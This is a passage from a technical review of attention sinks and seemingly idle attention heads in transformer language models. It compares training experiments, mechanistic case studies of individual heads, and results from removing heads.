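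Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) got a different result with larger models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. (This is not the Sun group that described massive activations in 2024.) They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. They also measure the sink rate on 64-token texts with a threshold of 0.3, but they count a sink anywhere in the first half of the text.

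To vary the context length, they changed which positions in a sequence contributed to the training loss.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

Increasing the context length sixteenfold, from 256 to 4,096 tokens, hardly changed the sink rate. Perhaps 256 tokens was already enough for the larger model to form sinks, whereas the small models were still gaining them at that length, but neither group tested this explanation.

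The sink rate collapsed when training no longer included predictions at early positions. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head that puts its spare attention weight on the first token can ignore distant text. This conclusion is open to doubt because the sink rate was measured on texts of only 64 tokens, and the models in the last three rows were never trained to predict anything at the first thousand positions. They may still use a sink at position 3,000. Their massive activations were also larger than the standard model's, by a factor of up to about ten, which suggests that some token still had a special role.

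### A fixed BOS token

Barbero and colleagues also varied the use of the BOS token in 120-million-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. Each training sequence contained several documents. Document masking stopped tokens from attending to earlier documents in the sequence, which ordinary masking allowed. In the runs with a fixed BOS, every token could attend to it.

| BOS in training | Masking | BOS in test text? | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
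|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | no | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Always first in the sequence | ordinary | yes | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Always first in the sequence | ordinary | no | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| None | document | no | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Before every document | document | yes | 83.33 | 2.67 |
| Before every document | document | no | 50.24 | 2.68 |
| Always first in the sequence | document | yes | 90.56 | 2.67 |
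| Always first in the sequence | document | no | 0.00 | 7.78 |

A model trained with BOS always in first position comes to depend on it. When BOS is removed, the sink disappears and the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900.

This doesn't prove that good prediction requires a strong sink, because the model had never processed a sequence without BOS, and removing the token could have disrupted much more than the sink. Models trained without BOS predicted just as well, one of them with a sink rate of only 28 percent. The Gemma 7B test of over-mixing has the same weakness.

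When each model is tested under the conditions it was trained in, the sink rate ranges from 28 to 91 percent across models, while the loss stays between 2.67 and 2.70. So if two model families handle the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token differently, that could easily hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one.

### Wider heads or more heads

A model can grow by adding heads or by making each head wider. Sun and colleagues varied head count and head width separately in their 7B design, which normally has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of width 128.

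| Heads per layer | Head width | Sink rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Width fixed at 128** | | | |
| 8 | 128 | 37.1 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 128 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 128 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| **32 heads per layer** | | | |
| 32 | 8 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 16 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 27.9 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 37.7 | 10.3 |
| **Heads times width fixed at 4,096** | | | |
| 512 | 8 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
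| 256 | 16 | 30.8 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 32 | 41.1 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 256 | 52.1 | 10.1 |

Increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 raised the sink rate by 9 points. Widening each head had a larger effect, raising the rate by 24 points from 8 to 32 dimensions and by 18 points from 32 to 128. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the sink's key has to point in a direction that separates it from ordinary keys, and a narrow head has few dimensions in which to do this.

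The effect is much weaker at the head widths that large models use. Doubling the head width from 64 to 128, with the number of heads halved to match, added only 2 points. In Gu and colleagues' 60-million-parameter model, the sink rate was 18 percent with 8 heads of width 96, and 11, 13 and 20 percent with 4, 2 and 1 proportionally wider heads, so there was no steady trend.

The model with 16 wide heads per layer has a larger share of sink heads than the model with 512 narrow heads per layer, but fewer in total (about 270 compared with about 1,800).

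Head width is constant across the Llama 3.1 models, so it can't explain their rising sink rate. Pythia 1B has wider heads than Pythia 410M but a smaller share of first-token heads. If wider heads favour sinks, something else must have lowered that share, such as having fewer layers or fewer heads. A direct test of the over-mixing argument would change only the number of layers, and none of these experiments does that.

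Some settings unrelated to model size affected the sink rate as much as head count did. Doubling the training tokens raised the 7B model's sink rate from 46 to 63 percent. Replacing its feed-forward network with an older, GeLU-based type raised the rate to 69 percent without changing perplexity.

### Sinks without massive activations

In most released models, massive activations help to give the first token a constant key. Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on them by changing how the model normalises its vectors. Adding a normalisation step to each layer's output reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink rate almost unchanged at 45 percent. In another model, they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately. This reduced the largest activation to 153, but the sink rate rose to 61 percent. Both models had slightly better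 perplexity than the standard model.

These models must give the first token a distinctive key by some means other than massive activations. Massive activations are a convenient way to form an attention sink, but a model can learn to form one without them.

### Three models during training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and one mixture of experts, OLMoE 1B-7B, through training, using up to ten saved versions of each. A head counts as a first-token head if it puts at least about a tenth of its attention weight on the first token, the same loose test Xu used to compare model sizes. The table gives the percentage of heads that pass.

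| Training tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9 | – | – |
| 20 to 23 | – | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 46.1 | – | – |
| 104 to 117 | – | 7.4 | 42.2 |
| 264 to 419 | 57.8 | 70.3 | 50.8 |
| 1,350 to 1,677 | – | 80.9 | 71.5 |
| End of training | 57.8 | 80.9 | 75.8 |

The share jumps from 7 to 70 percent between two neighbouring versions of OLMo, but rises gradually in the other models. The final shares range from 58 to 81 percent, although Xu's text gives the lower end as 52. Pythia's low final share is probably due in part to its short training of 300 billion tokens. OLMoE's share was only 51 percent after 419 billion tokens and kept rising for trillions more.

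No version of any model had a first-token head in layers 0 or 1. Xu calls this a property of the architecture, but the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer and attends to BOS by default. The result may be partly due to the test text, which consisted of filler and random tokens, apparently without BOS. The first layer of a rotary model has no simple way to detect that an ordinary token is the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS weakened sinks almost only in the first two layers.

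In Pythia and OLMoE, first-token heads appeared earliest in the middle and upper layers. OLMoE's layer 2 had none until about halfway through training. In OLMo, the early ones were lower, in layers 3 to 5 of 16. Xu's dates for OLMo conflict. Xu writes that the first such head appeared at 10 billion tokens, but the counts by layer show none at 52 billion.

Xu reports that induction heads formed 10 to 20 times earlier than first-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE, which the study lists as trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. OLMo had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and OLMoE had at least five by 20 billion. First-token heads didn't reach half of all heads until 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE.

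The comparison is uneven because the induction milestone requires only a few heads, while the sink milestone requires half of all heads. OLMoE already had about nine first-token heads at 20 billion tokens. The gap between the same milestones in Pythia is about fiftyfold, although 11 percent of its heads were already first-token heads when its induction heads appeared. In all three models, sinks keep spreading long after induction heads form, but only in OLMo is there evidence that sinks also start later.

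Some early induction heads later became sink heads. Xu found three in Pythia. Setting their outputs to zero shortly after they formed cut accuracy on an artificial copying task by 10.2 percentage points, but by the end of training it had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. An induction head in OLMoE that became a sink also stopped contributing to the task. Another switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when the model's accuracy was only 4 to 5 percent.

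First-token heads, by contrast, never changed back in any of the three models. A sink head in a finished model may therefore have been useful earlier in training. The copying task can't show whether it has since gained a different function.

### Other ways to switch a head off

If heads use the first token mainly to reduce their output, a model with another way to do this should have weaker sinks. One option is to add a term $c_i$ to the softmax denominator, where $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives token $j$:

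$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{c_i + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights can now sum to less than one. Miller's proposal sets $c_i = 1$ for every head. GPT-OSS uses $c_i = e^b$, where each head learns its own $b$. Gu and colleagues tested a more flexible version, in which each head learns an extra key $k^*$ whose value vector is zero, so that $c_i = \exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d})$ varies with the query.

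A constant of 1 barely reduces the attention weights unless the scores are very low. If 100 tokens all score 0, their weights still sum to 0.99. To reduce the sum to 0.05, the head would have to lower every score to −7.55. With a learned $b$ of 7.55, it could get the same sum while leaving the scores at 0.

Sigmoid attention removes the softmax denominator. Gated attention, as in Qwen3-Next, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate. The table compares models with and without these changes.

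| Change | Parameters | Sink rate, before and after (%) | Prediction error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid without normalisation | 60 million | 18.2, 0.4 | loss 3.73, 3.70 |
| Sigmoid without normalisation | 1 billion | 45.1, 2.5 | loss 3.07, 3.10 |
| Extra learned key with zero value | 60 million | 18.2, 0.0 | loss 3.73, 3.72 |
| One gate per head | 7 billion | 46.0, 6.4 | perplexity 10.1, 10.1 |
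| One gate per output coordinate | 7 billion | 46.0, 4.5 | perplexity 10.1, 10.0 |

The first three rows come from Gu and colleagues and the last two from Sun and colleagues. Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid attention weights to sum to one before calculating the sink rate. All these changes remove most sinks with little or no increase in prediction error, though sigmoid attention was slightly worse than softmax in the larger model.

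Heads still go idle when the extra key is added, but they can put their attention on that key instead. In 73 percent of heads, the key received an average weight above 0.3, which is four times the usual sink rate. This suggests that many heads would use a sink more if doing so had no drawback.

Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value vector. With a vector of length 5, the share of heads using that key as a sink fell to 44 percent. With length 20, it fell to 1.5 percent, and 26 percent of heads used the first token as a sink again. This is direct evidence that a sink needs a small value vector, because fewer heads used the extra key as a sink when its value added more to the output.

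In the gating experiments, sinks nearly disappeared only when each head or coordinate had its own gate that could adjust to the current context. The sink rate was 41 percent with a gate whose setting was fixed for each head, or with one that depended only on position. It was 31 percent with a gate based on the token's original embedding, or with a single gate shared by all heads in a layer. The gating explanation predicts this result, but the result doesn't rule out over-mixing, since a closed gate also limits mixing.

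Fu and colleagues observed that a learned sink in DeepSeek-V4 doesn't always replace the first token completely. They do not explain why, but the learned sink may not be flexible enough for every head. When Gu and colleagues made all heads in a layer share one extra key and value, 12 percent of heads went back to using the first token as a sink.

### Unequal heads without a first-token sink

Even without first-token attention, models use their heads unequally. Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters using ordinary attention, a learned sink like GPT-OSS's, or a gate for each head. Head width was 128 throughout, and the models ranged from 20 layers with 10 heads each to 32 layers with 16 heads each. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter.

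In every model, a few heads became much more active than the rest. This imbalance rose sharply at the start of training in models with explicit gates, and more gradually in those with ordinary attention or a learned sink. Fu and colleagues suggest that heads can become unequal only after a gate works, and that a model with ordinary attention must first shrink the first token's value and then learn to attend to it. Their measurements fit this order, but the changes overlap in time and no experiment tests whether blocking one step prevents the next.

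To even out the heads, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{N_L} N_h \left(\frac{\text{std}_h(\text{Imp}^{l,h})}{\text{mean}_h(\text{Imp}^{l,h})}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the ratio from their measure of head imbalance, calculated from the average gates of the $N_h$ heads in each of the $N_L$ layers. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.0001. The table gives bits per byte (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) and average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

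| Model and attention | Bits per byte, without and with penalty | Accuracy, without and with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, ordinary | 0.8152, 0.8123 | 39.5, 40.8 |
| 0.6B, learned sink | 0.8123, 0.8116 | 40.3, 41.1 |
| 0.6B, gated | 0.8176, 0.8121 | 40.4, 41.4 |
| 1B, ordinary | 0.7591, 0.7562 | 42.6, 43.4 |
| 1B, learned sink | 0.7583, 0.7567 | 43.3, 43.8 |
| 1B, gated | 0.7572, 0.7547 | 42.7, 44.0 |
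| 2B, ordinary | 0.7243, 0.7198 | 45.5, 46.8 |
| 2B, learned sink | 0.7226, 0.7202 | 46.4, 46.5 |
| 2B, gated | 0.7232, 0.7197 | 46.3, 47.7 |

The penalty improved both measures in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points of accuracy. The gains are small, and some benchmarks are noisy. On a coding test of 164 problems, for example, the penalty raised the smallest ordinary model's score from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, or six more problems solved. But the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in all nine pairs of models.

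Without the penalty, learned sinks and gated attention both had higher average accuracy than ordinary attention at every size. Fu and colleagues rank gated attention best overall, but without the penalty it scored lower than learned sinks at 1B and 2B, and it had the highest prediction error of the three at 0.6B.

The penalty encourages equal use of the heads in a layer, but not greater use. If every head has a gate of 0.1, the penalty is zero even though all of them are nearly closed. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that idle heads were wasting capacity, although the penalty made head activity vary more between datasets in the 2B models.

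Fu and colleagues also tried the penalty on models that were already trained, but the dominant heads changed little and the other heads' gates opened to match theirs. They then balanced all but the most active heads in each layer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy on reasoning tests by 0.5 points in Qwen3-4B, 1.7 in Qwen3-8B and 2.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. At least some idle heads in trained models may therefore still be able to learn something useful.

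## Close studies of heads whose patterns look trivial

A head that looks idle in a survey may do something useful, either on only a few tokens or through small changes in its attention weights. Researchers have examined a handful of such heads closely enough to tell whether they do.

### A rule for apostrophes

Barbero and colleagues compare Gemma 7B's apostrophe head to an if-else statement: it attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. They plotted the head's values for the text "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well.", which has 18 tokens including BOS. The condition holds at two of them, "ve" and "re". A head that followed the rule perfectly would put all its weight on BOS at the other 16, so its average weight on BOS would be 0.89. It would therefore count as a sink head even at a threshold of 0.8. In a text with one apostrophe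 per hundred tokens, the average would be 0.99.

The head's value vector is short at BOS and long at the apostrophe, so the head makes a large change only to the few tokens that follow an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues call its default of attending to BOS an approximate "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They did not remove the head or trace how later layers use its output, so its importance to the model is unknown.

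They also expect the rule to weaken in very long texts, because softmax divides attention among more tokens. If the apostrophe's score is 10 higher than every other token's, the apostrophe gets 96 percent of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens but only 18 percent when there are 100,000.

### Counting characters from the last newline

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but its input consists of tokens, which vary in length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The heads that count characters use the last newline as an attention sink.

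Gurnee and colleagues begin with an idealised head that puts all its weight on the newline at the start of a line. Each later token then takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the weight, which leaves the newline with $1 - \alpha j$ after $j$ tokens. Suppose the newline's value vector is zero, and every other token's points in the same direction $u$, with a length equal to the token's number of characters, $c$. The head's output is then proportional to the number of characters in the line:

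$$o = \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_j)\,u$$

For example, "The cat sat on" has four tokens of 3, 4, 4 and 3 characters, counting the spaces. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the newline gets 0.6 of the weight and the output has length 1.4, a tenth of the 14 characters. The head can't count past ten tokens, because the newline's weight has then fallen to zero.

The real heads each cover part of a line and give rougher estimates. Head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, and its output then indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, its output indicates about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.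 While it still attends partly to the newline, its output mixes the two estimates.

Unlike the sink in the idealised head, the newline here has an informative value vector. Full attention to it means that the line has just begun. A survey that treats newlines as sinks, as *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* does, would classify L0H1 as inactive at the start of every line, even though the head's output there contributes to the count.

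Several heads with different ranges can give a more precise count than any one of them. As a simplified example, suppose the newline's weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 between tokens 0 and 4 in head A, between tokens 4 and 12 in head B, and between tokens 12 and 24 in head C.

| Tokens since the newline | Newline's weight in head A | In head B | In head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
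| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Head A's weight alone doesn't distinguish 6 tokens from 18, but the combination of the three weights is different in every row. Each head's own correction for token length then helps convert the token count into a character count.

Adding the outputs also keeps different counts distinguishable after normalisation. Each layer-0 head writes almost along a single line in the residual stream. If the model stored the count along one line, it would have to represent up to 150 values by length alone, and normalisation removes most differences in length. The sum of several heads' outputs instead follows a curve, on which different counts point in different directions. Together, the outputs of five layer-0 heads explain 93 percent of the variation in the character count ($R^2$ = 0.93), and those of 11 heads from the first two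 layers explain 97 percent. The layer-1 heads improve the estimate by combining the layer-0 count with token lengths.

Other heads in the same model, called "boundary heads", attend to the newline to detect when the current line is about to end. The newline's vector contains the width of the line it ends, and these heads compare that width with the number of characters so far in the current line. Their query and key matrices align each count with a slightly larger width, so their attention to the newline peaks as the current line approaches its limit. One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but two more in the same layer peak at other distances, and together the three heads distinguish these cases. High attention to a newline can therefore indicate in one head that a line has just begun, and in another that the line is about to end.

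Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing the count. Removing the directions that represent the count from an early layer greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

They also found that the string "@@" can disrupt the counting heads. It marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code, where a line count might sensibly restart. When they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some heads split their attention between "@@" and the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

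### GPT-2 heads that encode position in their BOS weight

GPT-2 small has heads that use BOS in a similar way. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, examined three heads, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, that attend mainly to BOS at 90 to 100 percent of positions. The weight a token puts on BOS changes smoothly with position, so it can indicate where the token is in the text. The value vector at BOS can't do this by itself because it is the same for every reading token. The model's position vectors explain 99.6, 93.5 and 91.1 percent of the variation in the three heads' BOS weight. That weight falls over the course of a text in the two layer-1 heads and rises in L2H7.

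These patterns are positional, and an average would make them look like ordinary sinks. But the changing weight on BOS gives each token a signal of its own position. (Adler and colleagues' main text describes the heads as passing on the position of BOS, but BOS is always at position 0, and the measurements in their appendix concern the position of the reading token.)

GPT-2 already adds a position vector to every token, so this signal could be redundant. To test that, Adler and colleagues removed the position signal from the outputs of these three heads and two others, L1H2 and L1H10, and left the original position vectors in place. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 when they removed the same number of random directions. This effect is small, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.2 percent. The increase in loss was larger for tokens inside numbers,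 at 0.028 nats, and close to zero for punctuation.

Adler and colleagues found no such group of early heads in Gemma 2 2B and attribute this absence to the model's rotary encoding. These heads may therefore be a feature of older models with learned position vectors.

### Previous-token attention spread over several heads

The previous-token head is the standard example of a head with a trivial pattern and an important function, because it supplies the information that an induction head matches. Several heads can share this function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, in which the clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gives only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also give that token substantial weight.

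Their method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Training selects subcomponents so that the model needs only a few for any token and still works when various combinations of the others are missing, including those found by an automated search for the most damaging combinations. On average, the model needs 205 of about 10,000 subcomponents at each position. A layer's query matrix covers all its heads, so a single subcomponent can affect several of them.

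Two subcomponents in layer 1 produce most of the attention to recent tokens: number 316 in the query matrix and number 329 in the key matrix. In head $h$, this pair adds the following amount to the score that token $i$ gives token $j$:

$$(v_{316} \cdot x_i)\;\left(u_{316}^{h\,\top} R^{\,j-i}\, u_{329}^{h}\right)\;(v_{329} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' normalised vectors. The model needs the query subcomponent at 96.7 percent of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8 percent. If this makes the outer factors roughly constant, the score depends mainly on the middle factor, which changes with the distance between the tokens but not with the words. The previous-token construction that Barbero and colleagues proved for rotary models works similarly, with a fixed query and a fixed key. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the middle factor was strongly positive at short distances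 and weak or negative at longer ones, in L1H1 and other heads.

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism. But subcomponent 316 also works with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, so removing it disrupts both behaviours. In a more specific test on individual prompts, they removed only the joint contribution of subcomponents 316 and 329, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared.

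L1H1 takes part in both behaviours, so part of its attention is positional and part depends on where the punctuation is. "Previous-token head" therefore describes only some of what it does, and neighbouring heads also contribute to the previous-token behaviour. The heads seem to copy different information from recent tokens, because the directions they read from overlap no more than random ones would, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak. If the heads do copy different information, removing one would delete only part of what the model carries forward from the previous token.

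The subcomponents reproduce the model only approximately. The original model's loss is 2.71, compared with 2.84 to 3.02 when the unneeded subcomponents are fully or partly removed. The original model had reached losses in that range after 8 to 27 percent of its training. The removal test also measured changes in attention rather than in predictions, and it did not check whether induction got worse.

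### How well token types predict a head

Instead of starting from one behaviour, Adler and colleagues scored all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by how well token types alone predict their output. A type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, so every "cat" in a collection of texts has the same type. For each head, they measured $W_{st}$, the average attention that a token of type $s$ gives to type $t$ when $t$ is present. They also measured $\mu_t$, the average value vector of type $t$, after multiplication by the head's output matrix. If each type occurs once in a text $X$, the predicted attention and output are

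$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z}_{s} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_{st}\,\mu_t$$

The prediction uses which words are present but ignores their order. Adler and colleagues call it a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average. They then average the actual and predicted outputs over all texts for each reading type and compare the two averages:

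$$S = \text{mean}_s\left[1 - \cos\left(\bar{z}_s, \bar{\hat{z}}_s\right)\right]$$

Before the comparison, they subtract each set's mean over all reading types so that a constant output can't make a head look predictable. A score of 0 means that types fully predict the direction of the head's average output. The statistics come from 2 million tokens of web text and cover the 1,000 most common types, which account for about two thirds of those tokens.

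| Heads in GPT-2 small | Score | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H5, L0H10, L3H0 | 0.001 to 0.077 | attend to tokens of the same type as the current one |
| L0H7, L1H0, L2H3, L2H5 | 0.052 to 0.098 | attend to the previous token |
| L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | 0.248 to 0.262 | copy names from earlier in a sentence |
| L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 | 0.250 to 0.288 | induction |
| L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10, L2H7 | 0.341 to 0.412 | write position |

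The heads in the first row are duplicate-token heads. Their attention is almost fully predictable because each token always attends to its own type, either itself or an earlier copy. They are not positional, though, because the location of an earlier copy depends on the text.

Previous-token heads get low scores for a different reason. Suppose every text contains "the", "black" and "cat", with "the" directly before "cat" in half of the texts and "black" directly before it in the other half. The prediction splits the attention evenly between "the" and "black", which is wrong in every text because the real head attends to only one of them. Averaged over all the texts, however, the real head also gives half its attention to each word, so its score is low.

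The prediction contains no information about position, so the heads that write position have the highest scores even though their attention depends mainly on position. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a head's pattern is trivial.

Previous-token heads are near the bottom of the ranking and induction heads are near the top, although both are part of the induction circuit. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is typical of circuits that look things up in a text. In their account, the earlier heads have to label every token by the same rule, because later tokens may need any of those labels, and the later heads select which label to use. If so, some of the heads with the most uniform patterns supply the labels that heads with the most variable patterns select from.

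### Heads that look predictable on ordinary text

The same head can look very different on different text. GPT-2's induction heads rank in the bottom third when Adler and colleagues score each token of ordinary text separately. On repeated text, four of them show the largest increases of any heads in the model.

The contrast is even greater in Gemma 2 2B, where the strongest induction head, L15H0, ranks third of 208 heads by the averaged score but 203rd by the token-by-token score. The token-by-token score does not subtract the head's constant output, which may be most of what the head writes at rest. A survey of ordinary text could easily classify this head as inactive.

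Some of Gemma's most predictable heads also change their output when a prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow". Four of the 15 lowest-scoring heads are among the ten whose output changes most on at least one such task. For each task, Adler and colleagues took the changes in output from ten heads selected this way and added them to prompts without examples. The model then gave the right answer on 76 percent of antonyms and 93 percent of past tenses, but only 1 percent of capital cities. These results are for groups of ten heads, so they don't show what any one of the four contributes.

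Adler and colleagues also replaced the output of every head with the prediction from token types in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They did this for common reading types, which account for 65 percent of positions. At the end of training, the larger models had lower losses, but with the replacement all three models had similar losses. Much of the larger models' advantage therefore comes from computation that can't be predicted from token types. Some of that computation could still use trivial patterns, because the replacement discards word order and so disrupts previous-token attention too.

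### How researchers choose which heads to explain

Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking because the model does it reliably, and they expected such a task to have a clearer mechanism. They left some questions open, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. Adler and colleagues chose GPT-2 small for their detailed survey because earlier studies had already described many of its heads. They still could not confidently explain three of the 20 highest-scoring heads, and they based their descriptions of four others mainly on eight examples each.

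Apart from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and on one apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, the close studies used models with at most a few billion parameters. None of the studies examined any of the more than 12,600 heads in Llama 3.1 405B whose average BOS weight is above 0.8. The worked cases show that some heads with trivial-looking patterns are useful, but not how many. A random sample of first-token heads from a large model would give a better estimate if researchers also reported the heads they failed to explain.

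## What happens when heads are removed or their patterns are frozen

Close study can explain only a few heads at a time. To cover a whole model, researchers delete the outputs of many heads and measure how much worse it performs. This method predates large language models. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that trained transformers could lose several heads without a statistically significant drop in test performance, and that some layers needed only one head.

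The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, in 2022 and found that many of its heads and feed-forward networks were redundant when it learned tasks from examples in its prompt. These findings don't show whether the redundant heads had trivial patterns, because testing that requires an experiment that selects heads by their attention.

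### Zeroing different heads for each prompt

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For every prompt, they calculated one of their twelve inactivity scores for each head and set the output of every head past a threshold to zero, so the removed heads varied from prompt to prompt. They tried seven thresholds per score, aiming to select between 0 and 30 percent of heads on MMLU, and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the intact model's.

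The table gives that share in percent, averaged by family from their results. The first number in each pair comes from selecting heads by first-token weight, and the second from selecting them by whichever of the other eleven scores worked best for each model.

| | MMLU | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (4 models) | 6.2, 12.3 | 8.5, 15.2 | 17.1, 21.6 |
| OLMo-2 (4 models) | 1.4, 16.9 | 5.9, 18.2 | 7.0, 21.4 |
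| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | 5.7, 9.0 | 6.5, 11.4 | 7.3, 21.2 |
| All 14 models | 4.6, 12.2 | 6.9, 14.4 | 10.0, 21.4 |

On MMLU, first-token weight misses more than 7 percent of heads that other scores find. The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because the best of eleven was picked after the results were in. But one score, the length of a head's output relative to its layer's average, did well in almost every model, ranking first in 8 and among the top three in 13. First-token weight did worst in OLMo-2, whose models use more than one sink token.

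Results for single models are noisy, so the averages are more trustworthy than any one model's figure. On PIQA, when heads were scored by first-token weight, none were removable in Llama-3.1-8B but 31 percent were in its instruction-tuned version, although fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of head scores.

A head that is idle on one question may matter on the next, so the 12 percent doesn't mean that a model could permanently do without that share of its heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recount that Guo and colleagues had earlier zeroed single heads in Llama-2-7B and found that the effect could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. The method also doesn't save computation, because the best score requires calculating the head's output first.

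### Far more sink heads than removable heads

In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues counted 94 percent of heads as sink heads, while Barbero and colleagues, using a stricter threshold of 0.8, counted 46 percent, or about 470 heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 88 heads per MMLU question when they chose heads by first-token weight, and about 175 when they chose them by the length of the heads' output vectors. So most of this model's sink heads have not been shown to be idle.

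Part of the gap comes from the texts, since heads put less attention weight on the first token in MMLU's long prompts. Another part comes from the fact that a head can count as a sink head without ever shutting off.

The gap doesn't prove that the other sink heads are useful, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues deleted heads in groups. Deleting a few important heads can push accuracy below the limit even if the rest of the group does nothing.

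### Removing sink heads permanently

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tested whether models' strongest sink heads can be removed permanently. It first removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high sink weight left MMLU accuracy close to the intact model's, while removing one with a low sink weight had more varied effects. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B were a partial exception, because removing heads there sometimes lowered accuracy despite their high sink weights.

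The study then removed the heads with the highest sink weights all at once, leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows scores before and after removing an eighth of the heads. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8, 64.1 | 67.3, 66.9 | 64.9, 64.3 |
| MMLU | 59.7, 59.4 | 65.3, 63.4 | 70.1, 69.0 |
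| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 60.5, 58.8 | 70.4, 63.4 | 44.2, 37.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 34.8, 34.1 | 36.6, 32.9 | 75.0, 54.3 |
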